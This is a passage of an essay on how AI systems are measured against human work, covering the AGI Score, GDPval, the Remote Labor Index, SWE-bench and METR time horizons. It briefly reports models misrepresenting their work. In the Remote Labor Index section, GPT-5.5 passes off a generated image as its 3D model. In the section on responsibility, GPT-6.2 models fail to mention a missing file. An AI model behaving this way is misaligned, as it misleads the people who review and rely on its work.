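The estimate for work samples fell about as much as the one for ability tests, but for a different reason. The 1998 figure came from a review written before psychologists had statistical methods for combining studies. The new figure comes from a more careful combination of 54 studies, with an average correlation of 0.26 before correcting for unreliable ratings.

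In both years, work samples were ahead of general tests by a few hundredths. An employer choosing between two candidates will pick the better worker about 61% of the time with a work sample and about 60% with a general test. Across real jobs, the advantage of sampling has been very small, although McClelland's driving test makes it look obvious.

The evidence supports his broader idea better. The four strongest predictors in the 2022 list are all specific to the job, and Sackett and colleagues suggest that they predict well partly because they match the work more closely. But not all of them sample the work itself. A structured interview, for example, can ask candidates how they would handle an angry customer instead of having them handle one.

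Employers can also give a general ability test to school leavers and train those who do well, a use that the table doesn't show. A work sample is fair only to people who already know the job. This advantage of general tests matters less for an AI model, which developers have already trained by the time anyone considers using it.

A further problem with all these figures is that "job performance" has nearly always meant a supervisor's rating. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* (Richardson and Norgate, 2015) cites a study of salespeople in which general ability correlated 0.40 with supervisors' ratings and 0.04 with actual sales. One study can't show that ability tests mainly predict who impresses supervisors, but it supports McClelland's suspicion about the ratings. Work samples have the same problem, because most researchers checked them against supervisors' ratings too.

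### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply human intelligence testing to AI. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities, and it takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Psychologists developed this theory over decades by giving large groups of people many different tests and looking for sets of tests on which the same people did well. They grouped dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of items, into a smaller number of broad ones, such as visual processing, and put general intelligence at the top.

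Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100% would count as an AGI. Each ability is divided into parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for working out what other people know, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 got 7 of these 10 points. It lost 2 on induction and the 1 for adaptation, which involves sorting cards by an unstated rule with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback. The ARC puzzles also test on-the-spot reasoning, so the ability they measure makes up at most a tenth of the total score.

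| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | **27** | **57** |

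Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, rather than scoring systems on a fixed set of questions. They expect people to judge by hand whether a system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but two graders could give the same model different scores.

These results are old for this field. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting in September that people might look back on GPT-6 Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. The AGI Score seems well suited to testing this claim, but no one had published a score for Astra.

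GPT-5's zero for storing memories shows how this approach differs from judging by competence. The tasks include recalling an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day and summarising the end of a novel draft from the day before. Developers get around the weakness by giving a model a very long record to read, or a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. An employer would have less reason to mind, because a system that keeps good notes and balances the books every month has done the job. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect the workarounds to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, and an employer would notice those failures too.

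The zero also makes the total hard to interpret. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that, with equal weights, a system could score 9 points for speed and none for long-term memory, as if one made up for the other. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They say even a system that scored 90% would be badly impaired if it couldn't store memories, and they recommend publishing the ten separate results along with the total.

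*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, points out that CHC theory existed before the argument about AI, so nobody drew up its list of abilities to help or hinder a particular system. But choosing the tasks for machines and giving each ability 10 points were new decisions. The human tests weren't purely theoretical either. Richardson and Norgate describe how the test makers matched questions to schoolwork largely by intuition.

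In a similar scheme from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also divide general intelligence into ten faculties, drawing on neuroscience as well as psychology. Their testing procedure, described in Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, uses private questions, gives the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and reports where a system falls in the range of human results. Testing adults this way would show much more clearly what a "well-educated adult" can do. The scheme still depends on the assumption that faculties found in people are the right ones to look for in a machine.

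### Why the tests may not transfer

Psychologists validate a test for a particular population by trying it on a representative sample of that population (*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, 2025). Scores from two populations can be compared only if the test measures the same thing in both, a property called measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers can't interpret a model's score as they would a person's unless they check for this property.

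In one of the AGI Score's working memory tasks, the test-taker has to add a number to the end of a short list and then reverse the list. The task measures working memory in people because someone who hears the numbers has to hold them in mind. GPT-4 got full marks for this kind of memory, but it had the numbers in its prompt and could refer back to them at every step, which is closer to copying from a page.

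The clearest measurements of the problem come from questionnaires about personality and attitudes. People who agree that they are talkative, for example, usually disagree with a later statement that they are quiet. Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 language models. According to *GYROval* (2026), answers to such opposed statements correlated between −0.69 and −0.82 in people but between +0.61 and +0.81 in the models, so a model that agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. Such answering habits accounted for 81–90% of the variation among models and 9–16% among people.

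The usual checks may not catch this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models took a standard personality test. Their answers could look consistent by a common statistical measure but didn't group into the five traits that the test finds in people.

These results are only indirect evidence about intelligence tests, because a mathematics problem has a right answer and a model can't solve it by agreeing with everything. But the results show that a test backed by decades of research can stop working when a machine takes it.

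The greater difficulty with tests of ability is that a machine's abilities don't go together in the same way as a person's. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a short test of vocabulary and reasoning can indicate many abilities it doesn't test. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing memories, a combination that would suggest a brain injury in a person. AI models may have a common factor of their own, but it needn't connect the same abilities.

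CHC theory doesn't fill this gap because psychologists derived it from differences between people, and an ability that nearly every adult has to the same degree produces no differences. Knowing that a colleague's instruction from last week still applies, or that a file one has just deleted is gone, would hardly show up in such an analysis. A machine could match an adult on every ability in the theory and still lack one of these. Richardson and Norgate make a related point about people: the theory describes the statistical pattern of their scores but doesn't explain how their minds work.

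Work samples have the same problem, as the lorry driver's test showed, so 0.33, like 0.31, can't be carried over to machines.

The AGI Score might still predict useful work. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they say it is not a direct predictor of automation. Testing this would require scores for many more systems than the current two, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points.

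## Tests made of paid work

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the employment test, which would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary paid jobs that machines can do acceptably.

A lecture slide by Nilsson lists sample jobs, including meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. Since some of these jobs are physical, software alone could never score 100%.

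Nilsson also required a single educable system that people could teach to do any of the jobs. Without this condition, engineers could automate a thousand jobs with a thousand special programs, each as narrow as Deep Blue, and the fraction of jobs done would rise although no program was general. A score on the employment test therefore means little unless we also know how many separate systems were used and how much engineering each job took.

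Several later proposals resemble Nilsson's. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) traces the coffee test to a 2007 prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that no robot would ever make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The test requires acting in the physical world, but it covers a single chore, and a robot designed for kitchens might pass. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million on an online retail platform in a few months. This test needs no judge, but an AI could pass through luck or fraud, and most competent people would fail.

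Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test, from early 2026, is closest to what Nilsson wanted. A judge designs several days of work for a candidate, either a person or a machine, who uses a computer with internet access. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it works as well as a skilled person. The judge may choose any job, so developers can't prepare for a particular one, but two judges could choose different jobs and reach different verdicts on the same system.

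The large tests that researchers have actually run use many separate assignments instead of whole jobs. They apply McClelland's criterion sampling to machines.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from economic statistics. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and looked in each for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. It used GPT-4o to classify the tasks that a US Labor Department database lists for each occupation as digital or not. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. This produced a list of 44 occupations, in which Americans earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

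Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished version. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the example of an account manager who must prepare a quote for a medical equipment buyer from a price list and international standards. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm must combine two field reports into one report on an insurance claim. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220. An average task takes an expert about seven hours.

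To grade the published tasks, experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model did each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes named itself. Pairs of experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, so it takes many comparisons to establish a small difference between two models.

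Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did particularly well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 put stray black squares in more than half of its PDFs. When Patwardhan and colleagues changed its instructions, including telling it to check its pages as images before submitting them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

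### What a 39% win rate is worth

GPT-5 did the tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, but this comparison ignores the time it takes to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task when the result isn't good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the model's time, R is the expert's reviewing time, H is the time the expert would need without the model, and w is the model's win rate. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so

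T ≈ 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

With GPT-5, the expert would finish about 1.12 times as fast, saving 44 minutes on a seven-hour task. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the work would take longer than without a model. On these figures, a model starts to save time once its win rate passes about 28%. The calculation understates the time saved by assuming that the expert starts from scratch every time the model loses, but overstates it by leaving out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

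Scores rose quickly after that. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was winning or tying 74% of comparisons, according to Brand and Burnham. OpenAI has since made a harder version, GDPval v2, from long projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led the models OpenAI had tested and scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, while producing 22% less text. GDPval v2 is internal, so outsiders can't examine its tasks as they can the 220 published ones.

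### The Remote Labor Index

To build *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI started with jobs that clients had already paid for. They bought samples of 550 past projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website for freelance work, for an average of $41 each. They then added a few projects from elsewhere and discarded the unsuitable ones, which left 240.

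Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. In one, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. They therefore had three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether the AI's work met the brief equally well and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed by majority vote.

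The first rates, in October 2025, were close to zero. An agent called Manus did best, with 2.5%, or six projects. Those six were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, so it had mostly completed the cheaper ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.1% and GPT-5 scored 1.7%. Many failures were obvious even to non-experts. Nearly 18% of the submissions had corrupted files, and other failures included videos that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

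The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of careful judgement than it seems. If two people each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects, they would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything.

Some of the early failures may have been caused by the test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that models at first had only an hour for each project and lacked much of the relevant software. Better tools and more time didn't help much, though, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still scored only 4%.

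The rates then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which covered the results in July, gave 16.1% for Fable 5. By then each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The rise from 2.5% therefore reflects better harnesses as well as better models. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is easier to attribute to the models because both used the same kind of harness, although Fable 5 was more expensive to run and had three times the budget.

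The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the model itself was crude and misshapen. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to catch this, and the judge was no better at operating the software than the models it was grading.

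### Why the scores were so far apart

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 71% of comparisons on GDPval but completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. People who saw only the first score would have had a very different idea of what the model could do from people who saw only the second.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals, based on their own work | Mostly finished freelance projects |
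| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, drawings |
| Standard | As good as the expert's version, or better | As good as the freelancer's version, and acceptable to a client |
| GPT-5.2's score | 71% | 2.5% |

The tests' different standards don't explain the gap. Producing something a client would accept sounds easier than matching an expert, so scores should be higher on the Remote Labor Index. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a person's. The experts most often judged it acceptable but not as good, and rated it bad or worse only about 29% of the time. If GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, at most 18% of its work was unfit for use. By a standard of bare acceptability, it would have scored above 80% on GDPval. The Remote Labor Index is stricter than that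 because the work must also fulfill the brief as well as the freelancer's work did, but this makes its standard similar to GDPval's rather than thirty times as hard.

The amount of information the models had about each task doesn't explain the difference either, since both tests supply everything necessary. This makes the tasks more fully specified than most office work and probably raised the scores on both tests. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

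Task length is a more plausible explanation, and on GDPval the models' win rates fell as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did at least as well on projects that had taken people a long time as on quicker ones. The models still could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, though they could finish some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

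The remaining difference is the kind of work and the files it involves. More than half of the GDPval tasks rely on research, and most of the results are text or Office files, which language models handle well. Brand and Burnham point out that the Remote Labor Index favours multimedia because evaluators must be able to see or hear the result in a web browser. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming for this reason, although it is paid remote work that models do well. The models also had to use graphical software, often substitutes for the programs professionals prefer, and then look or listen to check whether a result such as a video or a building was right.

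This weakness may not last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the weakness explains how the scores on both paid-work tests could be accurate in 2025 and early 2026. The models were good at producing documents and poor at producing animations, and readers can't tell from either test's name which of these it mostly measures.

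A test made of real work still depends on someone's choice of work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared tests for AI agents with classifications of human jobs, and found that the tests were concentrated in different areas from most employment and economic value. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think that sampling the whole economy is a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, so they test those and deliberately omit government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%. Choosing work by expected revenue is a reasonable way to follow the industry's prospects but a poor way to measure generality, because it excludes work for being less profitable.

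### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, tried to cover more of the range of digital work. They grouped occupations that use similar software into 55 fields and had specialists submit projects that had taken them days or weeks. The test had 1,490 tasks when they published it in June, though some still awaited a final check. They released about a tenth of the tasks and kept most of the others private to limit contamination.

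Sun and colleagues mostly use scripts to check the result, rather than having experts compare two pieces of work. In a typical task, the work first has to pass a basic condition and then gets a score for quality. A program for a cutting machine might score zero if the tool would collide with something, however precise the rest of the program is. Scripts are cheaper than experts and aren't influenced by stylistic details such as em dashes, but they limit which tasks the test can include. Employers usually pay game designers to design games rather than copy them, but Sun and colleagues would reject a task that said only to design a role-playing game with monsters, because no script could determine whether the game was good. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because a script can compare the copy with the original.

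GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the best overall result in June, with full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks.

| Group of tasks | Full marks | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest (67 tasks) | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| One or more from each field (55 tasks) | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Hardest (38 tasks) | 0% | 11.2% |

No system in the main comparison got full marks on more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of the Claude Opus 4.7 failures they studied to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, rather than to poor execution. Models often wrote a quick script where a specialist would have used the proper software.

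In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had set a new record, 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Claude Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that these figures use partial credit, and that Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. Partial credit is useful for seeing whether models are improving, but the table shows how far it can be from the share of tasks a system finishes. That difference matters to clients, who would still need an accountant to correct a tax return that is 65% right.

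### The rest of the job

None of these three tests measures learning on the job, such as a new bookkeeper finding out over the first few months which clients pay late, which colleague knows about the old accounting system, and what the boss means by "soon". The model starts each task afresh, gets one brief and hands in its work. Learning on the job is what Nilsson meant by an educable system, and it depends on long-term memory, for which GPT-5 scored zero in the AGI Score.

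The tests also leave out most dealings with other people. GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require teamwork or talking to the client. An earlier test, *TheAgentCompany* (2024), put agents in a simulated software company where other language models played their colleagues. The agents had to ask these colleagues for what they needed, but simulated colleagues have no other work to do and won't remember later if an agent wasted their time.

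Responsibility is even harder to test. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that tests of finished work mainly show whether a system gets the work done and how well, and show less about whether a company can rely on it. In the GDPval study, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts, or at most about 2% of all its attempts, as catastrophic, meaning that the work would have done real harm, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. But a GDPval task is about a day's work, so an employee with the same record would make up to four such mistakes a year, which is more than most employers would tolerate.

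People responsible for a piece of work are also expected to say when something has gone wrong. Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* reports that in two of OpenAI's own tests, the GPT-6.2 models failed to mention an obstacle more often than earlier models had. In one example, the file they were meant to edit was missing. OpenAI said that extra instructions in Codex had reduced the problem. A grader who sees only the finished presentation may never learn that it is based on a guess.

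All three tests exclude physical work by design. Even in the occupations GDPval covers, up to 40% of the weighted tasks may not be digital, so a model could do every computer task in one of these jobs and still leave much of the work to a person.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI, has tried the newest models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the group's tasks. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities. One small research group's tasks don't represent the whole economy, but the group is in a better position than most test makers to know what its work requires.

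### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This competence-based definition is much like Nilsson's but sets a higher standard, since he required only that machines do jobs acceptably. Whether a system counts as AGI also depends on the economy. If machines took over most of today's work and people moved into new jobs that machines couldn't do, a system that once met the definition might stop meeting it.

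Mazeika and colleagues discuss a version of this problem. Electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. Mazeika and colleagues expect AI to be different, because a system that could do all current remote work, without having trained narrowly for each kind, would probably have the general skills to learn new work too. That seems right, but it depends on the system not having trained narrowly, which is Nilsson's condition again. A score on a fixed set of projects can't show whether a system meets that condition.

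None of the three tests comes close to measuring what Nilsson proposed, because they count tasks rather than jobs. Suppose a job consists of ten kinds of task, and a system has a 74% chance of matching an expert on each. If the chances are independent, its chance of matching the expert on all ten is only about 5%. In reality the failures would cluster, so the system might do some jobs well and others hardly at all, but we can't work out how many jobs are in each group from the share of tasks. The comparison with an expert is also too strict for Nilsson's purpose, because many employees who do their jobs acceptably would do worse than somebody with 14 years' experience.

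The tests also don't cover everything in OpenAI's definition. GDPval comes closest to measuring whether AI outperforms people, but it covers 44 of the 831 occupations for which Patwardhan and colleagues calculated total wages, and it can't show that a system is highly autonomous because every task comes with full instructions. The Remote Labor Index requires somewhat more independence, and the best system in July failed about 84% of its projects. Even a system with a perfect score might do worse than people at the kinds of work the index leaves out, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge.

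OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, may be right that AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra. To check this claim against OpenAI's definition, someone would have to give one system a broad sample of whole jobs for several months, teach it what a new employee would learn, and see how many employers wanted to keep it.

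## Software tasks, time horizons and work inside AI companies

Researchers have tested AI on programming more than on any other paid work. Open-source projects keep public records of bugs and their fixes, and a computer can often check a fix in seconds. Programmers at AI companies also give tasks to their companies' own models all day, and in 2026 some of these companies began publishing how often the models succeeded.

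### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects written in Python. For example, a user might report that a calendar program rejects 29 February in some leap years. For each problem, a programmer had already fixed the code and added tests, which are short programs that check whether other code behaves correctly. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. It passes if the tests that failed because of the bug now succeed and the tests that already succeeded still do.

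The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had 2,294 problems from twelve projects. Some problem descriptions were too vague to act on, and some tests checked for things the description never mentioned. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 programmers review a large sample, and kept 500 problems the reviewers considered fair.

McClelland would probably have liked SWE-bench Verified, because every task was a software repair that somebody had needed. But in February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) explains that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

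Contamination was likely because the projects had published the bug reports and the repairs years earlier. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory.

The tests were unfair because programmers had written them to check one particular repair. If that repair added a function called `check_leap_year`, a test might call it by that name, and a model that fixed the bug equally well but chose another name would fail. OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models often got wrong, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (about 59%). A model that solved every problem in the benchmark except these 82 would score about 84%. The best models were already scoring about 80%, so any further rise might have come from memorized repairs rather than better programming.

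SWE-bench Verified therefore produced both false passes, when a model remembered the answer, and false failures, when a test rejected a good repair. These errors don't necessarily cancel out, because one model may have memorised more of the repairs than another.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Even a fair test can miss much of what makes a repair good. The maintainers who decide which changes go into an open-source project may reject working code because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, for reasons like these.

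The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge an AI-written change, or accept it into the project. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. This is lower than the 80% on SWE-bench Verified, but the two benchmarks use different problems, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the stricter standard.

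Asking whether a maintainer would merge the code makes the test more like the job, but it also makes the result depend more on judgement. Two maintainers can disagree about whether code is clear enough, whereas an automatic test gives the same result every time. FrontierCode also starts from a change that somebody wants. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. OpenAI included FrontierCode 2.0 among the benchmarks it published with that model.

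### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do, counted in human working time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Unlike a percentage score, which can't go above 100, a time horizon can keep rising as long as METR can find longer tasks.

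METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has a model attempt the tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. One way to write it is

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)ᵏ

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and k is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is the odds of success, so an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1.

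Suppose a model tries 30 tasks of each of five lengths:

| Human working time | Tasks completed | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 of 30 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 20 of 30 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 15 of 30 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 10 of 30 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 8 hours | 6 of 30 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

The odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, so k is 1 and the curve passes through every point. The model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Real results don't fall exactly on a curve, so METR has to find the one that fits them best. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method and reported that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, and that models did worse on messier tasks.

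A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model may finish them much sooner. METR's main set of tasks consists mostly of software and research, so the horizon doesn't show that the model can do half of everything that takes a person two hours. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually, partly because the models saw poorly. This fits the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, where models had to work with graphical software. In the same note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, which is probably too short to pass Wozniak's coffee test.

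Longer tasks are not always harder for a model, either. The same note mentions SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI test made of freelance programming jobs. A job's price should be a fair guide to how long it takes a programmer, but price was unrelated to how often a model completed the job, and METR's researcher didn't know why.

### How the original tasks ran out

The 50% horizons in Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, show how quickly models improved on METR's tasks:

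| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few harder ones to find its limit.

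Small numbers of tasks had also caused problems earlier. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, completed about 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The essay objects that people were drawing large conclusions about the future of AI from only 14 samples.

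In January 2026, METR revised its task set, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR had timed people completing only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest. With the new tasks, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same.

The choice of tasks also affected the trend. With the new tasks, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March, METR (2026) also described a mistake in its curve-fitting, and correcting it reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. According to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, the best models had reached horizons of about 17 hours by April, and METR said it could no longer measure them accurately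 with its existing methods. The scale has no upper limit, but it saturated because people still had to make and time the tasks.

Nathan Witkin makes a more basic objection in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers, because its tasks are contrived and METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR had listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. A computer scores all of them, none involves working with anyone else, and a mistake has severe consequences in very few. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of an employee's work. But Witkin goes too far in doubting that the graph has much substance. An increase from 30 seconds to several hours is far too large to be explained by the choice of human testers, so models had clearly become much better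 at this kind of task.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR published new results on November 20, 2026, with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original paper's seven-month rate.

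This fast growth is in work that a computer can check. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) shows the difference between such work and judgement. It used a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which entrants are scored by time. It also used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated, where doing well means judging an argument sensibly.

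Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts. It suits the first sort of work better because it needs a quick way to check success, as AlphaGo's training did. Epoch AI had earlier looked for signs that AI progress was speeding up and found them mainly in programming and mathematics.

In METR's November results, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, which its staff then assessed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR's staff considered none of these tests useful. It also reports, in apparent conflict with this, that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

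Both statements can be true if work could meet the bar without being useful, just as a job applicant's trial assignment can earn an interview without being something the firm would use. On that reading, models had improved a good deal at designing tests in a year but had not yet produced one that METR wanted, so they were neither incapable of the work nor ready to take it over. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, partly because people have to mark every attempt.

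### What agents completed at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures from its own researchers' use of AI agents, which write code, run programs and carry out other work on a computer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the November update, estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
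| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Testing agents on work inside OpenAI is much closer to competence-based evaluation than METR's tests are. OpenAI's researchers chose the tasks because they wanted the work done, and an agent had to cope with the company's own code and whatever instructions somebody had typed.

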